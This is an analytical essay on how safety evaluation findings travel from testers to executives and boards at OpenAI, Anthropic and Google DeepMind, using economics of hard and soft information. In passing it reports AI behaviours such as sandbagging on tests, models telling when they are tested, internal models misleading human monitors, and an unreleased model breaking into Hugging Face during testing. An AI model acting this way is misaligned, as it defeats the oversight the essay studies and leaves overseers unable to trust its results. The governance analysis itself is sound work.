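# How safety evaluation findings travel up organisational chains within AI labs

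## What a safety finding is and what makes it checkable

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at the limit of what is currently possible. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) uses the term, and analysts at the California Assembly described these companies as developers of "the most powerful and expensive models", those that use an extraordinary amount of computing power. These companies test their models for danger, but the people who run the tests rarely decide whether to release the model. Their results and concerns pass through several people first, and may be lost or changed on the way. How much is lost or changed depends largely on whether the person who receives a report can check it.

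A safety evaluation is an organised attempt to find out what harm a model could do. Automated tests give the model a fixed set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer, and a program marks the results. In red-teaming, people act as attackers and try to make the model do something its makers forbid. In human trials, researchers compare volunteers who have the model's help with volunteers who don't. Alignment assessments examine what a model tends to do, such as deceive its users or quietly work around a restriction, rather than what it can do. Some of this work happens outside the companies. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, draws on two years of the institute's research on more than 30 frontier systems, in fields that include hacking, chemistry and biology.

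A finding here is anything someone has learned about a model's safety and could report upward, such as a test score or an expert's unease. The definition must be this broad because some of what testers learn never becomes a test result but may still be what an executive most needs to know.

### The reporting chain

In its simplest form, the chain has five links. A tester runs the evaluation and has the logs, the failed attempts and the memory of what was odd. A team lead merges the work of several testers into a summary. A review body, an internal group that examines evaluation results, compares the summary with the company's rules and makes a recommendation to executives. An executive decides, also considering the launch date and the competition. The board, or one of its committees, oversees the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's account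 of the upper half of such a chain, in which a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the outcome. Real chains are less orderly, since one person may hold two of the posts and a tester may talk informally with the chief executive.

Each step up the chain shortens the material, since nobody at the top could read thousands of test conversations. Those conversations might become a forty-page report, then a two-page memo, then a yes or a no. This shortening can do harm, which economists have studied in bank lending. In a survey of that research, Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, argue that reducing everything to a yes or no does little harm if no later decision depends on it. For cases where later decisions do depend on it, they cite work by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, in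 which people who see earlier decisions but not the reasons for them may ignore what they know themselves and follow the crowd.

Some developers judge a new model by how much danger it adds beyond that of models already in use, so the decision to release one model becomes part of the argument for releasing the next. By then, the doubts that accompanied the earlier decision may have dropped out of the record.

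### Hard and soft

The words "hard" and "soft" come from the same research on banks. *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (Stein, 2000) defines soft information as information that only the person who produces it can directly verify. Its example is a loan officer who has dealt with the president of a small company for years and has come to believe that the man is honest, prudent and hardworking. The officer may well be right, but he can't document this in a report in a way that would settle the matter for his superiors. A home mortgage application is different because the bank relies mostly on things like the income on the applicant's last few tax returns, which anyone at head office can read.

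Hard information is the kind that a subordinate can credibly pass up. Stein built a model of firms on the contrast between this and information that a subordinate cannot credibly pass up. His later essay, *Incomplete Contracts and the Role of Small Firms* (2015), traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 of knowledge that by its nature cannot enter into statistics and so cannot reach a central authority in statistical form.

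Liberti and Petersen describe hard information more broadly, by several characteristics. People almost always record it as numbers. Its meaning doesn't depend on the circumstances in which it was collected, so the receiver knows everything relevant that the sender knows. One person can therefore collect it and another can make a decision based on it, whereas the person who collects soft information is often also the one who decides. They stress that hard and soft information are two ends of a continuum.

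These two accounts mostly agree about banks, but they can disagree about an AI lab, where many numbers rest on somebody's opinion and much of the solid evidence is plain text. Stein's test is more useful there, with a small change to allow for the effort of checking. A hard finding is one the recipient can check without trusting the person who reports it. A soft finding rests on the reporter's judgement, and the recipient cannot check it with reasonable effort. These terms don't rank findings by value, and the loan officer's opinion of the company president could be worth more than the tax returns.

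People can also "harden" soft material by turning it into something more like hard information. The oldest example in Liberti and Petersen is the credit rating. American merchants in the early nineteenth century gave credit to people they knew. When railways and telegraphs let them sell to strangers, new agencies collected opinion and gossip from local merchants, lawyers and bankers and reduced it to two scores, one for wealth and one for the ability and willingness to repay. Merchants could then act on the judgement of people they had never met. For an extra fee, subscribers could read the full report on a customer at the agency's office. Historians who compared the two found that the full reports predicted business failures better than the published scores did, so the scores had left out some of the most important information.

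### Numbers, checks and relevance

Expressing a finding as a number doesn't show that the recipient can reproduce it or that it bears on the decision at hand, though people often treat it as a sign of both. The following examples, which are invented but ordinary, show how a finding can have some of these three properties without the others.

Suppose a tester reports that a model solved 18 of 60 hacking exercises, or 30%. This is about as checkable as findings in the field get, because a colleague with the same model, exercises and supporting software can run the test again. She shouldn't expect exactly 18 successes, since models answer with some randomness. With 60 exercises and an average success rate of 30%, the standard error of one run is at most √(0.3 × 0.7 / 60), or about 6 percentage points. A second run with 14 or 22 successes would therefore give her no reason to doubt the first,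 but a run with 45 would.

A finding that others can reproduce still needs two judgement calls before anyone can use it. The first concerns elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out the most that a model can do. If a model has a 10% chance of solving an exercise on any single try, its chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Both figures are correct and reproducible, but which one describes the danger depends on how many tries a real attacker would get, and on whether a better set-up would have raised the 10%. The second judgement concerns relevance. Exercises on practice machines stand in for an attack on a company that defends itself, and repeating them won't show how well they represent such an attack. Both judgements matter most near a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards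 or a halt. A score just under the threshold may reflect the limits of the tester's effort more than the limits of the model.

A hard number can also be manipulated by the people who supply its inputs. Liberti and Petersen describe a study by Berg, Puri and Rocholl of a bank that approved loans by an internal credit score. Loan officers repeatedly entered new values until the system approved the loan, learning the cut-offs in the process. Head office saw a proper score each time. A team that tried several test configurations and reported the one under the threshold would be doing much the same, perhaps without thinking of it as cheating.

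If a tester rates a model's honesty at four out of ten, her rating is a number, but it is still soft information. Liberti and Petersen make this point with an index of how honest a borrower is. Anyone can construct such an index, but for it to count as hard information, "your interpretation of a 3 must be the same as mine". A staff survey is partly hard and partly soft, because anyone with the response sheets can verify the count, but each answer is one person's opinion.

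Unlike the honesty rating, a red-teamer's transcript contains no number, but much of it can be checked. If a red-teamer hands over a conversation in which the model explains how to disable a safety system at a chemical plant, the recipient can read it, confirm from the company's logs that it took place, and send the model the same messages. The recipient therefore doesn't have to trust the red-teamer to know that the model produced this answer. But the transcript doesn't show whether the red-teamer needed two attempts or two thousand, or whether he has other transcripts like it. Judging whether the explanation would work at a real plant also takes a chemical engineer, who may not be available.

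A controlled trial of how much a model helps novices is expensive to repeat. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, set them a safe task that resembles a dangerous one, and compare how far each group gets. The result is a number with a margin of error. Anyone could in principle repeat the trial, but doing so takes new volunteers, supervision and perhaps months, so a review body that meets next week will not order a repeat. It can check the arithmetic, read the plan that the researchers wrote beforehand, and check whether any volunteers dropped out, but it has to trust the researchers on the rest. Whether the trial counts as hard or soft is therefore a matter of degree, which is why the continuum is worth keeping.

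A tester's remark that a model "felt" off is among the softest findings, with no number and nothing to rerun. It may still matter more to the decision than anything else in the file. Part of the reason, which Liberti and Petersen give for soft information in general, is that people often don't know beforehand what they will find or why it will matter, so nobody has prepared a form with a place to record it.

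A report that testers found no deception sounds mild, but it is among the hardest findings to check, because transcripts can prove that a model sometimes deceives but not that it never does. If testers examine 300 conversations and find no deception, the true rate could still be about 1% (at that rate, 300 clean conversations would turn up one time in twenty). For a model that holds a million such conversations a day, 1% is ten thousand. This estimate assumes that testers recognise deception whenever it occurs. If they catch only half the cases, the true rate could be about 2%. The estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, and models have become better at telling when they are being tested. How much the finding shows therefore depends almost entirely on how hard the testers looked, which a one-line summary leaves out.

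### What anyone has time to check

A finding may be checkable in principle even if no one who receives it has the time, access or knowledge to check it. Liberti and Petersen note that a loan committee has limited time and attention for each decision, and that the need to condense information grows with the size of the organisation and the seniority of the reader. An executive at an AI company could demand every log but almost certainly wouldn't have time to read them all. A board member may have the time but lack the expertise to judge whether a laboratory protocol would work.

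Outsiders more often lack the access they need to rerun a test. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for rigorous independent checks on AI companies, most third-party assessments rely on public information and products anyone can use. Rerunning an internal test can require the version of the model that the company tested, sometimes with its safeguards off, and the software around it.

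Whether a finding is hard or soft depends on who receives it. The transcript about the chemical plant may be hard for a team lead who can open the logs and put the same questions to the model, but soft for a director who sees one sentence about it in a slide deck. A finding can therefore become softer as it moves up the organisation, even if nobody changes a word. The director can ask someone competent to check it for her, but she then trusts the checker instead of the tester. This helps if the checker has no stake in the launch and reports to someone else, but very little if the checker is the tester's manager.

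### Five forms of distortion

Distortion here means any difference between what the tester found and what the decision-maker comes to believe. It needs no bad faith. An honest summary by a tired person will do. Five forms recur:

- Omission: a red-teamer finds a way round the model's safeguards on Thursday, and Friday's memo to the review body doesn't mention it.
- Selection: a team runs a test in three configurations and reports the one with the lowest score.
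- Softening: "the model helped me plan the attack" becomes "the model showed some room for improvement on misuse".
- False certainty: "we found no deception in 300 conversations" becomes "the model is not deceptive".
- Delay: the executive reads the result the day after the launch.

Omission drops a finding, while selection passes on a favourable one as if it represented the rest. Both leave the recipient with statements that are true. Hardness offers little protection against either, because a recipient can rerun the test in the memo and get the same score without learning that there were two other tests. Softening and false certainty change the wording, so they do more damage when the wording is all the recipient has.

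### How anyone outside knows

Almost everything the public knows about these chains comes from people with a reason to tell it in a certain way, and they differ in what they leave out. Nobody has traced a random sample of findings up the chain.

Company policies set out what staff should do, so they are good evidence of who holds which formal power but weak evidence of what happens just before a launch. Even a careful outside assessment has this limit if it scores only the written policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for example, gives the text of OpenAI's framework 75% for telling outsiders how its governance works and 10% for sharing information with other companies and governments.

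A company post-mortem can give far more detail about who knew what and when, because only the company holds the records. But the company also chooses which causes to discuss, and post-mortems exist mainly for failures that the public noticed. A finding that quietly stopped a release may leave no document, and a failure that nobody spotted will leave none, so post-mortems alone give a poor idea of how often the reporting chain works.

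Outside reviewers don't answer to the product team, but their independence has limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that when a review draws on confidential material, developers can substantially influence its timing, its scope and whether it is published. A company that expects a bad review can ask for a narrower one. Published reviews may therefore lean towards questions the company was content to have answered.

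Leaked messages are useful because people wrote them to colleagues at the time, not to the public afterwards. But the leaker chose which messages to pass on, and a single angry message seldom comes with the replies, let alone a record of any spoken conversation that may have settled the matter.

Testimony is another kind of evidence. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports published with the company's major launches, so he worked close to the point where internal results become public statements. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces passages in which Robinson says that he oversaw the reports for twelve frontier launches and that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He told an interviewer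 in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) that the company's habit of trying things out had worked well for chatbots, but that systems which act in the world need far more rigour and redundancy than he saw.

Robinson's account deserves a serious hearing because he is named and held that job. Readers can confirm his post, and former colleagues can contradict him. Joshua Achiam, whose time at OpenAI overlapped with his, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". But people who resign in protest are those who found the place intolerable, and contented employees rarely write essays about it. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Robinson has acknowledged engaging a public relations firm but maintains that the decision to speak was his alone. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* carries OpenAI's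 reply that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Neither the criticisms nor the reply traces a particular test result from a tester to an executive. They are useful evidence about the setting in which findings are passed up, but they don't show whether a given finding arrived intact.

Anonymous testimony can come from people who still work at the companies and may have good reason to stay unnamed. At about the time Robinson left, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it said were breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Staff who read about the dismissals will have thought about their own position. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. According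 to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some of them described internal models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. If that is accurate, it bears directly on any report that testers found no deception.

Readers cannot check it, however. "More than two dozen" doesn't show how many people the reporter approached, how many of them disagreed, or how many had seen the behaviour themselves rather than heard about it from a colleague. Both companies answered in general terms. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". For outsiders, the whole exchange is a soft finding, and they have to give it roughly the weight an executive would give to two dozen worried employees whose names and logs she could not see. That weight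 should be well above zero, since so many people are unlikely to have invented the same worry, but the finding would not settle a dispute over any single model.

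## The written reporting chains at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy on who must consider dangerous test results before a model is deployed. OpenAI leaves the final decision to its chief executive. At Anthropic the chief executive decides together with a second officer, and at Google DeepMind internal councils decide. The policies also differ in how much of the evidence these decision-makers receive and whether they are told about disagreements over it. Where a policy doesn't require anyone to pass a finding on, the finding moves up only if someone chooses to report it.

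### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, help with hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI applies the framework only to harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and handles smaller ones by other means.

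A finding enters this chain only if OpenAI's framework covers the model. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) if they substantially extend what such systems can do, even when only staff use them. Smaller updates are covered if they bring an unexpectedly large rise in capability. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

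Before release, OpenAI runs each covered model through what it calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests with a preset warning level. Testers must try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could, so they use its most capable settings, a version that rarely refuses, and the best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats the score as a lower bound on what the model can do. Staff send the advisory group a Capabilities Report with the results and "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation of the results".

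Those observations are the main way for soft findings to reach the group. A tester's remark that the model seemed to be holding back could be included, but whoever compiles the report judges whether it is noteworthy, and OpenAI doesn't specify who that is. The preparedness team is the most likely compiler, but whether it still exists is disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remains.

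The advisory group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. After reading the report, they can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or order a "deep dive", which may involve red-teaming by experts, laboratory trials or tests by an outside organisation. They can also ask independent specialists to assess the evidence. These powers let a reviewer who doubts a report get better evidence instead of simply accepting or rejecting the tester's word. But reviewers will only use them if something makes them suspicious. When all the scores are below their warning levels, the group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend nothing further.

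A model that crosses a threshold needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works, how much risk remains and any notable limits of the information. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. OpenAI also wants the group's demands for further action to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is a reasonable request, but it puts some pressure on the group to find a way to launch.

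Much less of the evidence has to reach the company's leadership. The group must give leadership its recommendation, the risks that apply and its reasons, but it doesn't have to forward either report. If the members disagree, the chair makes any final decision needed, so a group that split four to three could send up the same recommendation as a unanimous one. The framework neither forbids nor provides for a note of dissent.

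Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including accepting any remaining risk. It also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. Leadership can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster".

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above leadership and can review its decisions and demand reports and information from it. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course, which is on paper the strongest power in the chain. However, OpenAI promises the committee only "visibility into processes". It doesn't promise to send the committee the Capabilities Report, the recommendation or a notice that leadership has rejected one, so the committee has to know what to request from the people whose decision it is checking.

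Any employee can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive material. This modest right may matter more than it seems, because a tester who reads the summary can see whether her finding was still included after passing up the chain, which no executive is in a position to notice. She would not learn from it why leadership decided as it did.

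### A framework under revision

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company thought the text, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. It had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had written in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra may have reached that level before the update.

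The break-in also exposed a problem at the bottom of the reporting chain. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The 2025 framework applies to a model still in development if the company's forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk at that stage. A similar misjudgment can therefore keep a model outside the procedure, in which case there may be no report to pass up.

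OpenAI responded with monitoring that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and uses roughly 20% extra computing. In September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and software strengthens whatever earned a good score. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes two recommendations relevant to reporting. One is to store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter, which would make later findings easier to check. The other is an alarm that contacts a person on call and can pause the training run automatically. With such an alarm, software or an engineer on duty makes the first decision about a finding, hours or days before any committee could meet. The 2025 framework has a fast track for urgent cases, but its ordinary route is designed for findings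 that can wait for a written report.

OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement for the framework by late November 2026. In September it said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", and the guidelines didn't cover internal use or release of models. The 2025 text remains the best guide to who has formal power over those decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet its obligations under Californian and European rules, refers readers to the 2025 text for details of how the company governs deployment.

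The legal document widens the set of findings that count. Its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the thousands of deaths in the older framework. It also commits OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would stop holding. If staff describe those conditions honestly, the record will preserve doubts that would otherwise be lost after a launch. Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group inform this justification, as does outside advice "as available and appropriate". OpenAI also promises to present material changes in the framework to the boards of the OpenAI Foundation, through its safety committee, and of OpenAI Ireland. Those presentations would not include information about a particular model.

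The latest public account is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026. It describes safety reviews between the stages of a model's life, from research in sealed-off computer environments to use by staff and then release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's committee oversees them. This wording is looser than the 2025 text, under which every covered model's report goes to the group. The difference could be a real change or just loose phrasing in a blog post, and the new framework will need to be clear on this.

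### Anthropic's two signatures

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) centres on the risk report, in which the company argues how much catastrophic risk its models pose and whether their benefits justify it. Internal subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. The company then asks other staff for comments, especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and usually also consults trusted outsiders. The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The two judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide what to do about development and release.

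Both of them receive the full report with the comments attached, so the rules require dissent to be passed up to them. After approving the report, they must promptly share it, their decisions and the internal comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic's directors should therefore see critics' comments without having to ask for them.

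This arrangement handles soft findings better than OpenAI's, but it has gaps. Anthropic may also use the comments to improve the report, and the policy doesn't specify whether a comment that led to a change stays in the file. If an expert objects that a test was too easy and the drafters add a mild sentence about the limits of testing, senior readers may see only that sentence. Outside comments go to the chief executive and the officer but are not on the list of papers that the board and the trust must receive. Directors usually learn of the decision after it has been made, so objecting means asking two senior colleagues to reverse it.

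The officer's authority is also unclear. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer make the determination together, which seems to mean that both must agree. That would give the officer a veto, which OpenAI's advisory group lacks. But Anthropic doesn't specify what happens if they disagree, or who appoints and can dismiss the officer, and the veto would be much weaker if the chief executive could replace the officer.

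Many more people see the finished report than sign it. Anthropic must give the complete text to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to all staff with regular clearance, who were all entitled to the complete text until July 2026. Anthropic attributed the change to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. Two hundred readers are still a real safeguard against omissions, provided they include the people who ran the tests.

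The timing of risk reports leaves a larger gap. Anthropic publishes them every three to six months, each covering its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and releases models in between. If a new public model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already publicly analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis of it. It must do the same within 30 days for a model that staff use internally if that model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of runaway AI research. The policy requires the sequence of draft, comments, approval and notice to the board only for risk reports. The officer must still approve relevant release decisions, but the policy doesn't require anyone to send staff comments to the board with a separate analysis.

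The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a more direct route. The evaluating team's findings passed through the Alignment Stress Testing team, which looks for holes in the company's own safety arguments, and then went to the officer and the chief executive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in force at the time. Having an internal team with a standing duty to object is useful because individual testers don't have to raise the objections themselves.

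Anthropic has come to rely more on the judgement of the people in this chain. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy set required protections for each level of capability, and that the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. In principle, a test result above the threshold would have been enough to trigger these requirements. The 2024 version replaced tests specified in advance with a general case that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic's reason was that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The current policy goes further and calls for "a strong argument" that risks are under control. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

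There were good reasons to rely less on fixed tests, which go out of date and which people can learn to pass. But an argument is more subjective than a score, and the chief executive can check less of it. When Anthropic (2026) decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automated AI research, it acknowledged that ruling the threshold out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

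In a 2024 review of its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several tries or letting it reason step by step. Anthropic said its internal Capability Report had disclosed these limits. If so, the people who received the report learned of the limits along with the results, as they should have. This is Anthropic's own account, however, and the company also judged that the risk of having seriously underestimated the model was low.

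### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines capability thresholds called "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below each to give early warning. Under the February 2025 version, a response plan is required when a model reaches an alert threshold, and company governance bodies must review and approve it. The framework's examples of these bodies are Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Before a model that has reached a critical level becomes generally available, staff must also write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and a governance body must find it adequate. In September 2025, the company extended this kind of review to some large-scale uses of models inside Google.

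Google's technical reports on its Gemini models add some detail about the lower steps. People outside the development team run what the company calls assurance evaluations, and the results go to the Responsibility and Safety Council as part of the review before release. The developers learn the general findings but never see the individual test questions. They therefore can't tune a model to the questions, either by accident or deliberately, in the way the bank's loan officers adjusted inputs until the score came out right.

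The upper steps are harder to follow than at the other two companies. The councils appear only as examples, so an outsider can't tell which of them would decide a given case, who sits on it, or what happens if two disagree. The February 2025 framework doesn't name an individual responsible for the decision or describe any report to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google may have internal rules that cover all of this, since a large, old company is more likely than a young one to have a compliance department with its own procedures.

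### What reaches the top

The table compares the three labs' written procedures. OpenAI's column is based on its April 2025 framework, Anthropic's on its July 2026 policy, and Google DeepMind's on its 2025 framework and model documentation.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | Staff, team not named | Internal subject experts | Evaluators outside the development team |
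| Who reviews it | Safety Advisory Group | Other staff, usually also outsiders | Internal councils |
| What the decision-maker receives | Recommendation, risks and reasons | Full risk report with comments | Test results and, at a critical level, a safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A governance body, not fixed in advance |
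| Does dissent travel too? | Not required | Yes, as internal comments | Not specified |
| What the board receives | What it asks for | Decisions, report and internal comments, usually after approval | Not specified |
| Who may reverse the decision | The board | Not specified | Not specified |

None of the three chains requires raw data to reach the top. This is sensible because executives have little time, but it means they rely on the people who write the reports to convey findings accurately, especially findings that rest on judgement.

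OpenAI's framework covers sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Testers who suspect it should find a way of testing that overcomes it, or else use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored. A tester with no proof, only a few odd answers on a biology test, can therefore change the score that the advisory group sees, but somebody has to accept her suspicion first. If the person compiling the report dismisses it, the group may never hear of it. If the group hears of it and is unconvinced, the chief executive may never hear of it.

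At Anthropic, if the experts who draft the risk report leave out an evaluator's suspicion, she can still raise it in a comment, provided she is asked for one. The policy doesn't specify who is asked. Her comment should go to the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it arrives with everyone else's, and a director with little time to read them may overlook a few odd answers on a biology test. At Google DeepMind, the evaluator works outside the team that built the model, so her managers are less likely to be the people who want to launch it. The published procedure doesn't specify what would happen to her suspicion.

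All three companies also let employees bypass the usual reporting chain if they think the company is breaking its own rules. Anthropic also briefs its trust regularly and can call in outside reviewers. These measures help more when someone has deliberately ignored a finding than when a colleague has accidentally left it out of a summary, because the tester may not know it is missing.

### The dispute over the last word

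*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the scoring exercise of December 2025, gave OpenAI a fairly high mark for explaining its governance to the public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, asks OpenAI in the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* to remove leadership's power to override the advisory group. The two judgements are compatible, because OpenAI can deserve credit for stating openly that its chief executive may ignore the group even if a reader objects to that rule.

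The objection is understandable, because the chief executive feels the pressure of the launch date more than anyone and usually can't check the evidence himself. He can also override the group and leave little record of it. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasons, and to publish its own reasoning for major releases, but it doesn't promise to record why leadership rejected a recommendation or to tell the public that it did. Holding him to account afterwards would do little for the victims of a catastrophe.

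There is nonetheless a serious case for leaving the decision with one accountable person. If an advisory group can block a launch, the executive and the group share responsibility for it. When a release goes wrong, the executive can blame the group for not stopping it, and the group can reply that it judged only the evidence it received. The group also looks at a short list of extreme risks, and someone has to weigh these against other considerations, such as a security hole in the old model that the new one fixes. An executive who can act without the group can also halt a model as soon as they hear of a sudden danger.

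A veto could also make the group's advice worse. Advisers who can't stop a launch have little reason to soften their opinion. Once their vote is worth billions of dollars, people will try to influence it, and the easiest way is to choose who votes. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and decides each year whether to reappoint them. If leadership lost its override but kept this power, the pressure would move from the recommendation to the appointments, where it would be even harder for outsiders to see. A veto therefore makes sense only if leadership also can't replace the members, which is a bigger reform than removing the override.

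A smaller change, which would deal with much of the problem, is to let leadership keep the decision but require it to give written reasons whenever it rejects the group's advice or acts without it. Those reasons would go automatically to the board's committee with the group's own text attached. The board can already reverse decisions, but it has no guarantee of hearing about the ones most worth reversing. Executives who know that the directors will read both sides will probably override the group less often, and with better reasons. This wouldn't help with findings that never reached the group, and it relies on directors who are willing to act. Dario Amodei, whose signature is one of the two that Anthropic requires, makes a related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers "are willing (or required)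 to hold it back when something looks wrong".

Anthropic already has a narrow rule that requires the board and the trust, as well as the chief executive and the officer, to approve some risk reports. It applies when a decision to go ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models create anyway. The rule is well aimed because this argument depends on Anthropic's beliefs about its rivals' models and safeguards, which are hard for anyone to check, and because it is the argument that a company in a race will find most tempting. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the adjustment, satisfy itself that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival, but it doesn't need the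 board's approval.

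## Why people shade their reports, and why checkable results resist it

A tester and an executive can agree on every fact about a model and still want different things done about it. The tester may want a month of extra safeguards, while the executive, who also has to consider customers, rivals and a budget, may think a week is enough. If the tester expects a plain report to get too weak a response, she has a reason to make the finding sound a little worse than it is, and a product manager who wants to launch has a reason to make it sound a little better. Both can do this without writing anything a colleague could show to be false, since "concerning" and "notable" may both be fair words for the same result. Differing aims can distort a report even when nobody is afraid, though staff may also hold back out of fear.

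### Messages that nobody can check

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and that the recipient can't verify. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows how serious a matter is, and a receiver has to act on it without knowing. Both want a stronger response when the matter is more serious, but one always wants somewhat more than the other, and both know this. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth falls in, never its exact value. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identified mistakes in the original proof and gave a correct one, so the theorem still holds.

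An example shows why exact reports fail. Suppose a finding's severity lies between 0 (harmless) and 1 (catastrophic), with every value equally likely, and the company's response lies on the same scale. The executive wants the response to equal the severity, while the tester wants it to be 0.1 higher. Each one's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the distance between the actual response and the one they want. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the gap between what testers and executives want at an AI lab.

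Suppose the executive takes the tester's reports at face value. When the tester finds a severity of 0.5, she wants a response of 0.6, so she reports 0.6. The executive works this out and starts subtracting 0.1 from whatever she reports. She then has to report 0.7 to get her 0.6, so he subtracts 0.2, and soon he can no longer infer the severity from her reports.

The executive can still trust a vaguer report. Suppose the tester says only "minor" or "serious", and the dividing line is 0.3. If the executive hears "minor", he knows that the severity is between 0 and 0.3, so he responds at the midpoint, 0.15. If he hears "serious", he responds at 0.65. A tester whose finding is exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so she doesn't mind which word she uses. Below 0.3 she prefers the response to "minor", and above it she prefers the response to "serious", so she has no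 reason to misuse either word. A dividing line at 0.5 would not work, because the two words would then bring responses of 0.25 and 0.75. A tester with a finding of 0.45, who wants a response of 0.55, would say "serious" even though her finding is below the line.

In *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, Dean (2017) shows that neighbouring ranges must differ in width by four times the gap between what the two people want. With a gap of 0.1, the widths of 0.3 and 0.7 differ by the required 0.4. A third message is impossible because the second and third ranges would be at least 0.4 and 0.8 wide, which together exceed the whole scale. Three messages would need a gap below 1/12 (about 0.083). At a gap of 0.25 or more, even two messages are impossible, and the executive has no reason to believe anything the tester tells him about severity.

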